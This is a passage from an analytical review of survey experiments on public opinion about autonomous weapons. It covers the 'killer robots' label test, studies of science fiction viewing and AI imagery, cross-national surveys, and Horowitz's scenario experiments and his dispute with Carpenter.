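For a random sample of 500 people from a population in which 55% oppose the weapons, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 500), or about 2.2 points. This is the typical distance between the sample's percentage and the true one. The standard error of the difference between two such samples is √2 times as large, about 3.1 points, because chance affects both. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives the 95% margin on the difference, about 6 points. If the label had no effect, chance alone would still produce a gap in 19 out of 20 such experiments, but one smaller than 6 points.

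An effect has to be larger than 6 points before researchers can count on detecting it. If "lethal robots" raised opposition by exactly 6 points, chance would push the observed gap below the threshold in about half of all experiments, and the researchers would report no significant effect. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detection, which requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, or about 9 points with two groups of 500. The same calculation gives the following figures for other group sizes, in percentage points.

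| People in each group | 95% margin on the difference | Smallest effect likely to be detected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 20 |
| 250 | 9 | 12 |
| 500 | 6 | 9 |
| 1,500 | 4 | 5 |
| 4,500 | 2 | 3 |

These figures are slightly too low for Carpenter's survey. A simple random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of 3.1 points, but YouGov reported 3.6, presumably because it weighted the answers to match the population, which makes percentages more variable. The survey was about as precise as a simple random sample of 740, so the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points and the smallest effect it was likely to detect is about 10.

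Even so, the experiment could easily have detected an effect as large as the gap of more than 35 points between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" in the General Social Survey. In Carpenter's sample, opponents of the weapons outnumbered supporters by 29 points, far more than any effect of the label that the experiment could have missed. If the two groups differed by less than 3.6 points, opposition in the group that read only "robotic weapons" must have been within about two points of 55%, so most of the opposition was there without the words "lethal robots" or "killer robots". If McNeal meant that the name had created the opposition, he was wrong about these respondents.

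He could still be right that the name adds a little. If the people asked about "lethal robots" had been 3 points more opposed than the others, the true effect could plausibly have been anything from a 3-point fall in opposition to a 9-point rise. An experiment of this size would miss a real 5-point effect nearly two times in three. Support for the ban campaign was 53%, so a 5-point loss would have meant a campaigner could no longer truthfully write "most Americans", although supporters would still have outnumbered opponents by about two to one. The experiment also cannot rule out a small loss of support through ridicule.

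### The people who had seen the most science fiction

In 2018, Carpenter and Kevin Young, a political scientist at the same university, published a fuller study in International Studies Quarterly, which they summarised for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and television franchises they had seen from a list of hits, several of which featured killer robots. Half answered these questions before the ones about autonomous weapons, and half afterwards.

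A second experiment varied the order of the questions to test priming. Only people who saw the film list first had just been reminded of killer robots when they were asked about weapons. The study therefore tested the effects of both the label and the reminder, and also measured how much science fiction each person had watched.

Young and Carpenter tested four hypotheses, which they called framing, priming, literacy and messaging. Pintér (2026) lists them in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of research on how science fiction affects views of AI and robots. Framing was the effect of the label, and priming was the effect of the film questions. The literacy hypothesis was that people who had watched more science fiction would be more opposed to the weapons. The messaging hypothesis was that viewers of frightening franchises would be more opposed than viewers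 of hopeful ones.

The label again made no significant difference, even when Young and Carpenter allowed for other influences on people's answers. The film questions had no significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. The results partly supported the messaging hypothesis, since viewers of dystopian franchises such as *The Terminator* were more often opposed than viewers of *Star Trek*.

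The 2018 finding about the label almost certainly comes from a more careful analysis of Carpenter's original poll, not from a second sample. Pintér dates the data to a 2013 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, which matches that poll in year, company and size. Young and Carpenter also mention an "earlier exploratory analysis" that had found no effect of the label, and Carpenter wrote in 2013 that the wording test was part of a new project on popular culture. Statistical controls can correct for a chance imbalance between the groups, such as more young men in one of them, but they can't make up for having too few respondents, so the limits worked out above still apply.

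Young and Carpenter's finding about heavy viewers needs more caution than the finding about the label, partly because it rests on fewer people. If a fifth of the sample, 200 people, counted as heavy viewers, about 100 of them would have seen the film questions first and 100 afterwards. With groups that small, as the table shows, the margin of error on the difference is 14 points, and researchers could reliably detect only an effect of 20 points or more. A statistically significant effect in such small groups is usually overestimated, because only samples in which chance exaggerated it would have passed the threshold. Treating viewing as a scale instead of dividing people into groups would use the data more efficiently, but the result at the top of the scale would still depend on relatively few people.

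The 2013 press release contains a plainer example of the problem. It reports that active-duty troops were the most hostile group, with 73% against autonomous weapons and 65% strongly against. This finding would be important if reliable, because troops might have to fight beside the weapons. But active-duty troops make up only about one in 200 American adults. Unless YouGov recruited extra troops, a sample of 1,000 would contain about five, and one more or one fewer opponent would change the result by 20 points.

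Looking at many subgroups also makes false findings more likely. If a researcher compares ten separate groups and there is no real effect in any of them, the chance that at least one comparison will appear significant at the usual 5% level is about 40%. Young and Carpenter had reason to expect an effect among heavy viewers, who know the stories well and so might respond to a reminder of them. But they still had to decide how many films made a person a heavy viewer and which franchises counted as dystopian, and different choices might have given different results.

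If priming has a significant effect among fans but not among other people, that does not establish that the two groups responded differently. Researchers have to test the difference between the two effects, and that estimate is even less precise than the estimate of either effect alone. With 200 heavy viewers and 800 other people, the margin of error for the difference would be about 15 points.

YouGov randomly chose which respondents saw the film questions first, so a larger effect of that order among fans is experimental evidence, though imprecise. But people chose for themselves whether to watch *The Terminator*, so fans may have differed from other people to begin with. The order of the questions may also have affected who counted as a fan. Respondents who had just said they opposed robot weapons might remember more killer-robot films than they would have at the start of the survey, which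 would produce a link between viewing and opposition in the half that answered the film questions last.

Even if the effect on fans is real, it may have little influence on national opinion. Suppose heavy viewers are a tenth of the population and their viewing makes them 20 points more opposed. National opposition would rise by only 2 points, too little for a survey of 1,000 people to detect. Young and Carpenter similarly argue that few people may have mentioned science fiction in their comments because there are few fans. They also suggest that opposition comes mostly from legitimate fears of the weapons rather than from campaigners' language. Their results are evidence against campaigners' language as a main cause, but comparing labels cannot show whether the fears are legitimate.

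### One country and a few words

All this evidence comes from Americans. Bode and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, observe that studies of opinion on autonomous weapons usually cover a single public, most often a Western one, and that little is known about whether stories about AI influence people elsewhere. Translation can also change what the label suggests. The Hungarian phrase "gyilkos robotok" can also mean "murderous robots", which suggests a crime more directly than the English does. A null result for "killer robots" in the United States is therefore a weak guide to how Hungarians would respond to the Hungarian phrase.

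The respondents also saw the term "killer robots" only once or twice and answered within moments, while a newspaper reader may see it in headlines for years. Carpenter also gave both groups the definition first, so everyone knew that the machines would choose whom to shoot. That may have alarmed people enough that the label added little. The label could matter more in an experiment without a definition.

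But the neutral wording might be less neutral if the survey doesn't define it. Millar and Moon use the term "Terminator Bias" for people's tendency to rely on films when a survey asks about "autonomous weapon systems" without explaining them. In that case, earlier exposure to films (pretreatment) could hide the effect of the label, since both groups would be picturing the same kind of film robot.

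Familiarity with the name was probably a smaller problem in 2013 than it would be now. The campaign launched publicly in April and YouGov interviewed people from 10 to 12 May, so few respondents can have heard much of the slogan, even if most knew the films. Both the phrase and the weapons have since become common. Jungherr and colleagues describe military AI in 2026 as a fixture of modern conflict and no longer only a speculative concern for specialists, citing autonomous drones in Ukraine and the reported use of AI to choose targets in Iran. People who have watched footage of real drones may now picture those drones regardless of the label used. Others may have read about killer robots so often that the phrase no longer frightens or amuses them. Either would make a null result more likely today, but that result would reveal little about the name's effect when it was new.

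As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the label test. Pintér's review of English-language research up to 2025 describes about ten studies of ordinary people's reactions, and only Young and Carpenter's is about weapons. Later experiments on autonomous weapons have mostly varied the facts of the case instead of the name. *Algorithmic Aversion?* has "killer robots" in its subtitle, in quotation marks, but concerns accidents, responsibility and dignity. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports an experiment in several countries on the risk of hitting the wrong target and the type of adversary. According to that paper, earlier experiments relied almost entirely on American respondents.

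A better test of the label would put the words "killer robots" in the question about the weapons themselves, leave out the definition for some respondents, and ask everyone how seriously governments should take the issue as well as whether they oppose the weapons. The main expense would be recruiting enough people. A survey as large as Jungherr and colleagues', with 9,000 respondents split in half, should be able to detect an average effect of 3 points. Its results within any one of its nine countries would be no more precise than Carpenter's 2013 test.

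## How films and images could shape opinion, and what has been measured

Carpenter's wording experiment could test only the immediate effect of a phrase on readers. If films influence opinion about autonomous weapons, most of that influence probably came earlier, when people watched the films. Researchers have proposed several ways this could happen. The proposals differ on who should be affected and how quickly, so evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

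### How a film might change someone's mind

In 2017 the political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave proposed that fiction gives people a kind of second-hand experience, which they call "synthetic experience". Few people have fought in a war or dealt with a hostile government, but many have followed such events in novels and films. On this account, people who become engrossed in a story later draw on it much as they draw on their own past. They interpret unfamiliar events by their resemblance to the story, even though they know it is made up. Someone who has never heard of the Harpy may therefore feel that they already know how an armed machine behaves when nobody is controlling it.

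Laboratory work supports a modest version of this idea. In 2003 the psychologist Elizabeth Marsh and two colleagues reported that people who had read short stories containing false facts later repeated some of them as answers in a general knowledge test. Daniel and Musgrave offered looser evidence, showing that American politicians and commentators had cited Tom Clancy's thrillers when discussing real events. *Popular Culture Matters* (Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues, 2019) collects other scholars' responses. David Sylvan objects that the politicians may have turned to Clancy because they already agreed with him. Valerie Hudson adds that people take in many contradictory stories, and that a story helps persuade others only if they know it too.

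Daniel and Musgrave reply by comparing popular culture to dark matter, which physicists cannot observe directly but need to explain how galaxies hold together. The comparison is a little generous to their theory, because physicists can calculate how much dark matter a galaxy requires, and nobody can do the same for the share of an opinion that news, schooling and conversation leave unexplained.

Cultivation theory, which the communication researcher George Gerbner developed from the 1970s, holds that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to think the real world resembles the one on screen. For instance, they overestimate how violent it is. Later researchers applied the theory to single genres. Under this theory, if science fiction mostly shows machines attacking people, those who watch more of it should be more afraid of such machines.

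The prediction depends on how science fiction portrays machines. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, note that earlier writers thought menacing machines outnumbered friendly ones on screen but had not counted systematically. There are many friendly ones, such as Data in *Star Trek*. Even the Terminator series has one in its second film (1991), where a reprogrammed Terminator protects a boy and obeys orders. Bode and colleagues point out that it also uses force with superhuman precision, which supporters of autonomous weapons hope for.

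A third proposal is that people absorbed in a story, a state psychologists call transportation, argue with it less than they would with a speech or a leaflet because they are busy following the plot. The effect should therefore be strongest in the most absorbed viewers, and a photograph should produce very little of it. Absorption does not necessarily lead to fear. David Kirby, who studies science in cinema, has argued that even frightening films can make a technology attractive, and that the horror film *The Lawnmower Man* (1992) helped to create enthusiasm for virtual reality.

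The last proposal is that films supply images that spread through jokes, stock photographs and conversation, and so can shape the opinions of people who have not watched the films. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, looked for these images in interviews with 60 students in Budapest, none of whom studied science or engineering. They held half the interviews in 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and half in 2024 and 2025. They asked the students to imagine a very bad future and a very good one involving AI and robots, and asked separately what future they expected.

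Only 15 of the students liked science fiction, but 50 mentioned it without prompting. Of the eight who said it had not influenced them, seven still brought it up. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." The students described bad futures easily and in detail, often using a film title as shorthand. The good futures they described were vaguer and usually resembled the present with more household help.

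Yet most students did not expect the futures they had taken from films. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. The rest typically said that it exaggerated a real problem, and many thought anything like a machine uprising was 100 or 200 years away. A few had reacted against the films' pessimism and become more optimistic about AI. In the later interviews, students relied less on films and more on their own use of programs such as ChatGPT.

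These interviews show that a film can dominate what people picture without settling what they believe. A respondent who thinks of the Terminator when a pollster mentions autonomous weapons may still answer the question on other grounds. Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that resemblance to a film plot can lead people to dismiss a real concern. Some of the campaign's critics feared its name would have the same effect. The interviews are less useful for estimating how common these reactions are, because the sample was small, young and educated, and asking people to imagine the worst possible future with robots invites answers drawn from films.

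### Menacing pictures and written warnings

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested the effect of pictures in an online survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. The researchers then randomly varied a sentence of text and a set of pictures, for a total of sixteen combinations.

A quarter of the sample read no further text. Another quarter read that some people say AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. The third group read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", and the fourth read both sentences. The pictures also varied. Some people saw none, some saw an Amazon smart speaker with the logo of Apple's Siri, some saw two friendly-looking household robots, and the rest saw a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the murderous AI of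 a 2015 *Avengers* film.

The researchers measured support for AI from 0 (lowest) to 4 (highest) by averaging answers to three questions, about developing it, funding research on it and banning it altogether. People who read the hopeful sentence averaged 2.59, those who read the warning averaged 2.41, and those who read no extra text averaged 2.50. The difference between the hopeful and warning groups was statistically significant but small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who read no extra text.

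The pictures had no significant effect by themselves. With about 480 people in each picture group, the experiment would probably have detected an average shift of a sixth of a point, so seeing a Terminator once is unlikely to have a large effect. But the effect of the pictures depended on the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw Siri and the smart speaker with the hopeful sentence, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the film villains with the warning. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people unsure what a picture implied about AI could interpret it when a sentence conveyed the same message.

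The gap of almost half a point probably overstates the combination's effect. Each of the sixteen groups had only about 120 people, so chance alone would typically put the highest and lowest averages about 0.3 points apart, even if neither text nor pictures had any effect. The researchers' overall test indicates that text and pictures interacted, but it doesn't identify which pairings were responsible. The researchers report no separate test comparing the warning illustrated with film villains to the same warning with no picture, which is the comparison an editor would need when deciding whether to put a Terminator above a worrying article.

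Even the least supportive group, who had just read that AI might end humanity and seen a picture of Skynet, leaned slightly towards supporting AI, averaging above the neutral point of 2. But nobody in the experiment got a wholly neutral introduction. Everyone read a definition that mentioned "computers being able to think for themselves", which may have reminded people of film machines before any picture appeared.

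Longer texts seem to have larger effects. In May 2024 another American team gave people a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI, and gave a control group only a definition. On seven-point scales, the risks article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points and raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21. The benefits article raised support for development by 0.24 points but did not significantly change views on regulation.

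The comparison with the control group is flawed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so its less attentive members could stay in. That left 1,330 people in the control group and fewer than 900 in each of the other groups. Some of the difference between groups may therefore come from how attentive their members were, and the effect on support for regulation is small enough for this to matter. The articles were about jobs, schools, health care and surveillance, so the study shows that a written argument can increase demand for rules on AI in general. It did not test whether a film image can do the same for rules on weapons.

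### Six months of viewing, news and conversation

Seeing one picture in a survey is very different from watching films for years. Brewer and colleagues came closer to studying ordinary viewing by following up with people from the picture experiment. In March 2020, they had asked participants how often they watched science fiction, followed technology news and talked about new technology. In September and October, they interviewed 1,205 of them again and examined whose support for AI had changed.

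The amount of science fiction people watched did not predict any change in their support. It also did not predict how supportive they had been in March, once the researchers adjusted for age, education, politics and other differences. Following technology news did predict a modest rise in support.

Science fiction did seem to matter in combination with other habits, but the direction depended on the habit. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the researchers' statistical model predicted average support of 2.89 for regular viewers of science fiction and 2.30 for those who seldom watched it. Among regular science fiction viewers, it predicted 1.77 for those who often talked about technology and 2.65 for those who seldom did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that favourable news made the friendly machines on screen seem more believable, while people talking about technology dwelt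 on the frightening ones because they make better stories.

The explanation is plausible, but the figures describe people at the extremes of two habits at once, and there cannot have been many such people. Adding the combinations to the model raised the share of variation it explained only from 48.5% to 49.3%. If the explanation is right, the result for weapons could be quite different. In the researchers' sample of news stories about AI from those months, 55% presented it as social progress and 33% as a danger. Stories about autonomous weapons are surely less positive, so following the news might strengthen the effect of a frightening film instead of softening it.

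The March survey also asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI. Science fiction came up in 11% of answers, but only 35 people, under 2%, named the Terminator or Skynet. People who mentioned science fiction were no less supportive of AI than others. People who mentioned dangers, such as job losses or machines taking over, were less supportive. Similarly, Carpenter found in 2013 that few opponents of autonomous weapons wrote about a robot uprising. The 11% may be too low, because more than 500 people mentioned robots, and those who typed only that word could have been picturing either factory machines or robots from films.

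The panel can detect only changes in opinion between March and October. Someone who saw *The Terminator* at fourteen and has distrusted armed machines ever since would show no change. The null result is therefore stronger evidence against a continuing effect of recent viewing than against a lasting effect of films seen long ago.

### Dystopian stories and radical action

*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) provides some of the best evidence that fiction can change political attitudes. Jones and Paris studied dystopian fiction, the genre of *The Hunger Games*, in which people live under cruel governments and often rebel. Across three experiments, dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The researchers found no evidence for the common belief that such stories make people trust politics less or feel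 less able to influence it.

The two results together suggest that people took more than general gloom from the stories. They seem to have learned that drastic resistance can be right. If films about killer machines work in a similar way, it matters what their heroes do. In the second Terminator film, the heroes break into a company's laboratory and blow it up to prevent the machines from being built, and no character proposes a treaty. A viewer could become convinced that someone must stop such machines, but that governments will not.

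The experiments therefore make it more believable that a film could influence views on autonomous weapons, but they do not show in which direction. Approving of violence against a tyrant is very different from supporting a protocol negotiated by diplomats in Geneva. The villains usually differ too, since dystopian rebels fight governments and the Terminator's victims fight machines.

The finding on trust is somewhat relevant to arms control, because people who think every government cheats have little reason to want a treaty. If dystopian stories made people more cynical about politics, they might reduce support for a ban while increasing fear of the weapons. Jones and Paris found no sign of this cynicism. However, their experiments concerned political trust in general, and someone can trust their own government while assuming that Russia's will violate a treaty.

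### Stories about armed machines in four countries

Most of this research is about AI in general and comes from the United States, but Bode and colleagues asked about AI in war, in four countries with different film traditions. YouGov surveyed 508 people in France, 510 in India, 508 in Japan and 511 in the United States in December 2022 and January 2023.

Respondents read short descriptions of four kinds of story and said which they knew. In the first, AI produces smarter weapons, which can attack people or protect them. In the second, a malevolent superintelligence overthrows its makers. The third was about machines that raise the question of what it means to be human, and the fourth was about machines that serve as friends, guardians or servants. Most people in the four countries were familiar with these stories. The story about smarter weapons was the best known everywhere, and the one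 people most often said had influenced their thinking. The superintelligence story ranked second for reported influence, except in Japan, where it had little.

When asked what these stories left out, Indian respondents were the most likely to name films. More than a quarter did, mentioning *Robot* (the Tamil film *Enthiran*), its sequel *2.0* and *Ra.One*. Japanese respondents referred more vaguely to anime and books, though some named the film *AI Collapse*. French respondents named no French story about armed AI. Some quoted a warning attributed to Rabelais about science without conscience, and in a later answer one said the Swedish series *Real Humans* had convinced them that laws were necessary. People in all four countries mentioned the Terminator.

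Many respondents, especially in the United States, also raised worries that the uprising story leaves out: that bad people would misuse armed AI or that it would malfunction. Bode and colleagues conclude that the Terminator may be less influential than people commonly assume. Their four descriptions could partly account for this. An uprising was already on the list, so asking what the list overlooked invited people to mention something else.

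Only 9% of Indians said that none of the four stories had influenced them, the lowest share of any country, and the films they name include robots that turn on people. Yet India was the only country in the 2020–21 Ipsos poll where a majority favoured autonomous weapons. This does not fit easily with the idea that films about rogue machines turn people against such weapons. Films might still make some Indians more cautious, but other influences must outweigh them.

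Responses from Japan suggest that friendly robots in fiction do not make people comfortable with robots of every kind. Writers on technology often describe the Japanese as fond of robots, and trace the fondness to characters such as Astro Boy, a robot child who fights for peace. Yet most Japanese respondents who gave a substantive answer were critical of weaponised AI, and some objected to war itself or mentioned the country's pacifist constitution. When asked what the stories overlooked, only one respondent praised AI as a weapon. Japanese support for autonomous weapons was also very low in the 2018 Ipsos poll.

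The friendly-robot account could still be true of robots in homes and hospitals, which the survey did not cover. Many respondents in Japan were also uncertain. When asked what the stories overlooked, 43% answered "don't know", and 48% were unsure whether they knew any stories about machines as companions. Because so many people had no clear view, it would be a mistake to recast Japan from a robot-loving nation to one firmly opposed to armed robots. Bode and colleagues add that survey respondents in East Asia tend to avoid extreme answers.

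Bode and colleagues then asked respondents whether popular culture had influenced their thinking about regulating such technologies. In India 57% said yes, as did 51% in the United States and 39% in France, while 51% in Japan were unsure. The paper's conclusion states that most French respondents reported an influence, which is inconsistent with the 39% figure.

A "yes" to this question is hard to interpret because it could come from someone whom films had frightened into wanting rules, or from someone who had decided the fears were only film fantasies. When the survey asked people to explain their answers, 42% of American, 50% of Indian, 58% of French and 76% of Japanese respondents said they didn't know. Most of those who did explain supported regulation, but few mentioned a connection to anything they had watched. The researchers interpreted the answers qualitatively and did not test statistically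 whether people who knew the uprising story were more supportive of rules. They say they cannot judge how much popular culture affects views on regulation.

### Choice, time and the difference between AI and weapons

People choose which films they watch, which weakens the panel study as it did Young and Carpenter's finding about heavy viewers. People who already distrust machines may watch these films because they enjoy seeing that distrust confirmed. People who love gadgets may watch the same films, which would hide a real effect because these viewers were more favourable to begin with. Statistical controls help only with the differences that researchers measured.

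The Budapest interviews suggest that pretreatment is a problem here too, since people who never saw *The Terminator* may still have absorbed its images from jokes and headlines. Researchers would need a comparison group of people who had never encountered those images, and most countries may have hardly any left.

Experiments avoid the problem of choice, but the AI experiments described above measured opinions within the same short survey. A picture's effect could disappear by the next morning, or it could grow. The psychologists Markus Appel and Tobias Richter reported in 2007 that the persuasive effects of fictional stories can increase over time, perhaps because people remember a claim after forgetting that it came from a story. Measuring opinion only once, a few minutes after exposure, can therefore overstate or understate the lasting effect. A single picture also cannot reproduce the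 repetition that cultivation depends on or the absorption in a plot that transportation depends on.

Most of these studies asked about AI, not weapons. When Americans in 2020 said whether they supported AI, many were probably thinking of phones, jobs and factory robots. In Jungherr and colleagues' survey, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, so a film that makes people more afraid of AI may not make them want to restrict autonomous weapons.

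## How military effectiveness and need change support

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought Carpenter's 2013 survey was hard to interpret because it asked about autonomous weapons without describing a battle. He argued that people who hear about the weapons "in a vacuum" might picture *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, or might be objecting to weapons in general rather than to autonomy. So he told respondents what autonomous weapons would do for the United States and looked at how many still objected.

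### Horowitz's scenarios

Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, describes two survey experiments with a convenience sample of Americans, meaning that he recruited people who were easy to reach and did not match them to the population. The baseline question used a definition close to Carpenter's, then asked whether respondents approved of the United States developing the weapons. Among respondents, 48% were opposed, 38% were in favour and 15% were unsure.

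Carpenter had found more opposition (55%) and less support (26%), but she had asked about using the weapons in war. Some people will let their country develop a weapon they would not want it to use. Given the different questions and samples, the two surveys agree fairly well.

Other respondents got the same explanation with a scenario added. Millar and Moon list four scenarios, in which the weapons would either attack or protect, and would either be more effective than the alternatives or not. In the protective scenarios, the weapons would defend American personnel on naval ships and military bases against foreign militaries and militant groups. Horowitz also tested the effect of reading that other countries were developing the weapons.

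Support rose significantly when the weapons seemed more necessary, for instance because they would protect troops or because rivals were building them. In a later lecture at Colgate University, Horowitz said that people's moral qualms "go away" when they hear that adversaries already have the technology. This claim was stronger than the one in his article, which concluded only that opposition depends on context. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a report on the lecture in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News, adds that a cost-benefit framing raised support even when people read that the weapons would be less effective than human forces. This seems to be a mistake, because Horowitz has written that he compared "more effective" with "not more effective" and never described a weapon that was worse than the alternatives.

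The protective scenario is also easy to approve of, like the defensive system in the nine-country survey of 2026. Someone could support it and still want to ban machines that hunt people.

### The nuclear experiments Horowitz followed

Horowitz took his approach from research on nuclear weapons. Some political scientists had argued that a taboo, a widespread revulsion at these weapons, helps explain why no government has used one in war since 1945. In 2013 Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported an experiment testing whether Americans shared this revulsion. Respondents read that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a laboratory in Syria, and chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike to destroy it. When both strikes were equally likely to succeed, fewer than one in five preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half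 did. The researchers concluded that most people judged nuclear weapons by their results.

In those versions, both strikes would kill about 1,000 civilians. In another version, the nuclear strike was again twice as likely to succeed but would kill 25,000 civilians, compared with 100 for the conventional one. The share who preferred the nuclear strike fell to 39%, although 52% said they would approve if the government went ahead with it. Brian Rathbun and Rachel Stein later varied the number of deaths and found that this strongly affected people's willingness to use nuclear weapons. Sarah Kreps found a similar pattern in polls about drones. Many of these polls were worded as if drone strikes were legal and effective. Support was lower without that wording, and lower still when the question mentioned civilian casualties.

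People do not always give civilian deaths much weight. Sagan and Valentino reported in 2017 that most Americans would back a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. Researchers can learn how people make this trade-off only if their scenarios describe both sides of it. Horowitz's scenarios described safer troops and better weapons but did not mention civilian deaths. Later experiments have varied the risk that an autonomous weapon hits the wrong target.

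### The dispute with Carpenter

Carpenter accepted that the scenarios had changed people's answers, but she disagreed with Horowitz that this change made it "too early" to argue that autonomous weapons violate the Martens Clause because the public opposes them.

She argued that a survey can get almost any answer by asking leading questions, and that Horowitz had measured how far people would depart from their moral views for practical reasons. She compared this to surveys on torture. Some people become more willing to approve of torture when a survey describes a ticking bomb and assumes that torture will reveal its location. Yet polls throughout George W. Bush's presidency found that most Americans opposed torture, even in scenarios like this. In her view, conscience is the part of people's opinion that resists such pressure.

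Her other complaint was that Horowitz gave respondents only reasons to support the weapons. Her own respondents had worried about civilian deaths, malfunctions and governments going to war more readily, and he tested none of these concerns. She wrote that he would have been the first to object if she had described only weapons that malfunctioned or slaughtered civilians.

Carpenter preferred to ask a plain question and then let people explain their answers. Some advocates of autonomous weapons make the moral argument that machines would commit fewer war crimes than soldiers do. In Good Authority, Carpenter reported that hardly any supporters in her survey made this argument and that few expressed concern for foreign civilians. Supporters mostly cited American lives and opponents moral principles. She concluded from these explanations that opinion might be split but that conscience favoured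 caution. In a comment beneath Horowitz's reply, she wrote that he had asked people to "turn their consciences off long enough to answer your survey questions".

She wrote that 50% of Horowitz's respondents stayed strongly opposed even after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective. This figure is puzzling because only 48% had opposed the weapons at all in the baseline, and the scenarios were supposed to have reduced opposition. The 50% may come from a different question, such as one about using the weapons rather than developing them.

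Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience directly, and had wanted to know how firm the opposition was. Carpenter had already shown that most people disliked the weapons, so Horowitz tested the arguments most likely to change their minds. If those arguments had failed, that would have been strong evidence that the objection was settled. He left out harmful scenarios because he expected them to increase opposition, though he thought someone should test them.

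He also denied that answers to a neutral question are closer to what people really think. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, so their answer to a plain question may be a passing reaction that they would abandon after hearing a politician's or campaigner's arguments, which are always part of public debate. He did not think written explanations solve the problem, because people often cannot put their moral intuitions into words.

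Millar and Moon think that scenarios like Horowitz's mostly measure opinions about the task the weapon performs. They give the example of asking whether a government should develop "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. Someone who doesn't know what a phased cyclotron is can still say yes because they oppose terrorism. People who approve of autonomous weapons that protect troops may likewise simply approve of protecting troops. A *Washington Post* report on a poll about killing terrorist suspects said that Americans love drones. Millar and Moon suggest it should have said that Americans love eliminating terrorist suspects. They object less to Horowitz's other condition, in which the weapon is more effective than every alternative, because effectiveness is a fact about the weapon itself and may matter morally.

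If their criticism is right, Horowitz needed a comparison group that read the same scenarios with remote-controlled weapons instead. Moon and two colleagues made a similar comparison in a survey published in 2012, which asked people about arming remote-controlled Predator drones and then about developing Predators that select their own targets. People who accepted the remote-controlled version mostly gave practical reasons, such as keeping soldiers safe. When the same people rejected the autonomous version, they argued on principle that humans should always make life-and-death decisions. This suggests that autonomy itself bothers people, contrary to Horowitz's worry that they might just dislike weapons. However, only the description of the remote-controlled drone mentioned the safety of pilots, which may have prompted some of the practical reasons.

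### Public conscience and changeable opinion

Horowitz's results count against the claim that the American public rejects autonomous weapons regardless of the circumstances. An advocate who uses polls to invoke the Martens Clause would need to admit that many people make exceptions. Even Horowitz's baseline result is a problem for that argument, because the 48% who opposed the weapons were less than a majority.

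The results are much weaker evidence about whether the weapons offend people's consciences. Most moral opinions weaken in some people when the stakes rise, as they did in the surveys on torture and nuclear strikes. If any increase in support under favourable conditions disproved a claim under the Martens Clause, the clause could hardly apply to any weapon, including those that governments have already banned. The relevant questions are how much opposition remains, how high the stakes must be before it weakens, and whether people know about the harm when they change their minds. Horowitz's experiments partly address these questions.

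Carpenter's distinction between conscience and interest also has a weakness. She notes that the laws of war call for commanders to weigh military necessity against humanitarian concerns. Someone who takes soldiers' lives into account is therefore doing what the law calls for, and wanting a conscript to survive is a moral concern as well as a national interest. Horowitz, in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, adds that nothing in the clause stops people from making a moral judgement by comparing costs and benefits. People answering without prompts also tend to give whatever comes to mind first, which for some will be a film.

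A better test would describe a weapon's military benefit and whom it might kill, and would ask about a rule as well as the weapon. The University of Maryland's 2025 survey did some of this. After considering arguments from both sides, 74% of respondents favoured a ban treaty. Experts from each side had reviewed the arguments, though arguments are less vivid than a story about troops under attack. Support had fallen from 81% in 2024, a larger drop than chance would explain if the two samples were of similar size.

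### Which weapons Americans find too horrific

Researchers can also judge how strongly people object to a weapon by seeing what they will give up to avoid using it. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) did this for six types of weapon with a conjoint experiment, in which researchers build each option from randomly chosen features to estimate how much each feature contributes to people's choices.

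In a January 2023 survey, 1,046 American adults imagined that Japan was fighting China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea. The American military was considering a strike on a factory that made weapons for China or Russia. Each respondent saw ten pairs of possible strikes. The strikes differed in the target country, the type of weapon, the chance of success (65% or 95%) and whether they would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people. Respondents rated their approval of every strike from 1 to 5 and then chose one from each pair.

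The table shows how much each feature changed the average approval rating. The starting point, a conventional strike on a Russian factory with a 65% chance of success and "some" deaths, scored 2.84.

| Feature of the strike | Change in approval |
|---|---|
| Cyber weapon | +0.06 |
| Cluster munitions | -0.24 |
| Chemical weapon | -0.73 |
| Biological weapon | -0.76 |
| Nuclear weapon | -0.91 |
| 95% chance of success | +0.18 |
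| "Many" deaths | -0.33 |
| "A massive amount of" deaths | -0.57 |

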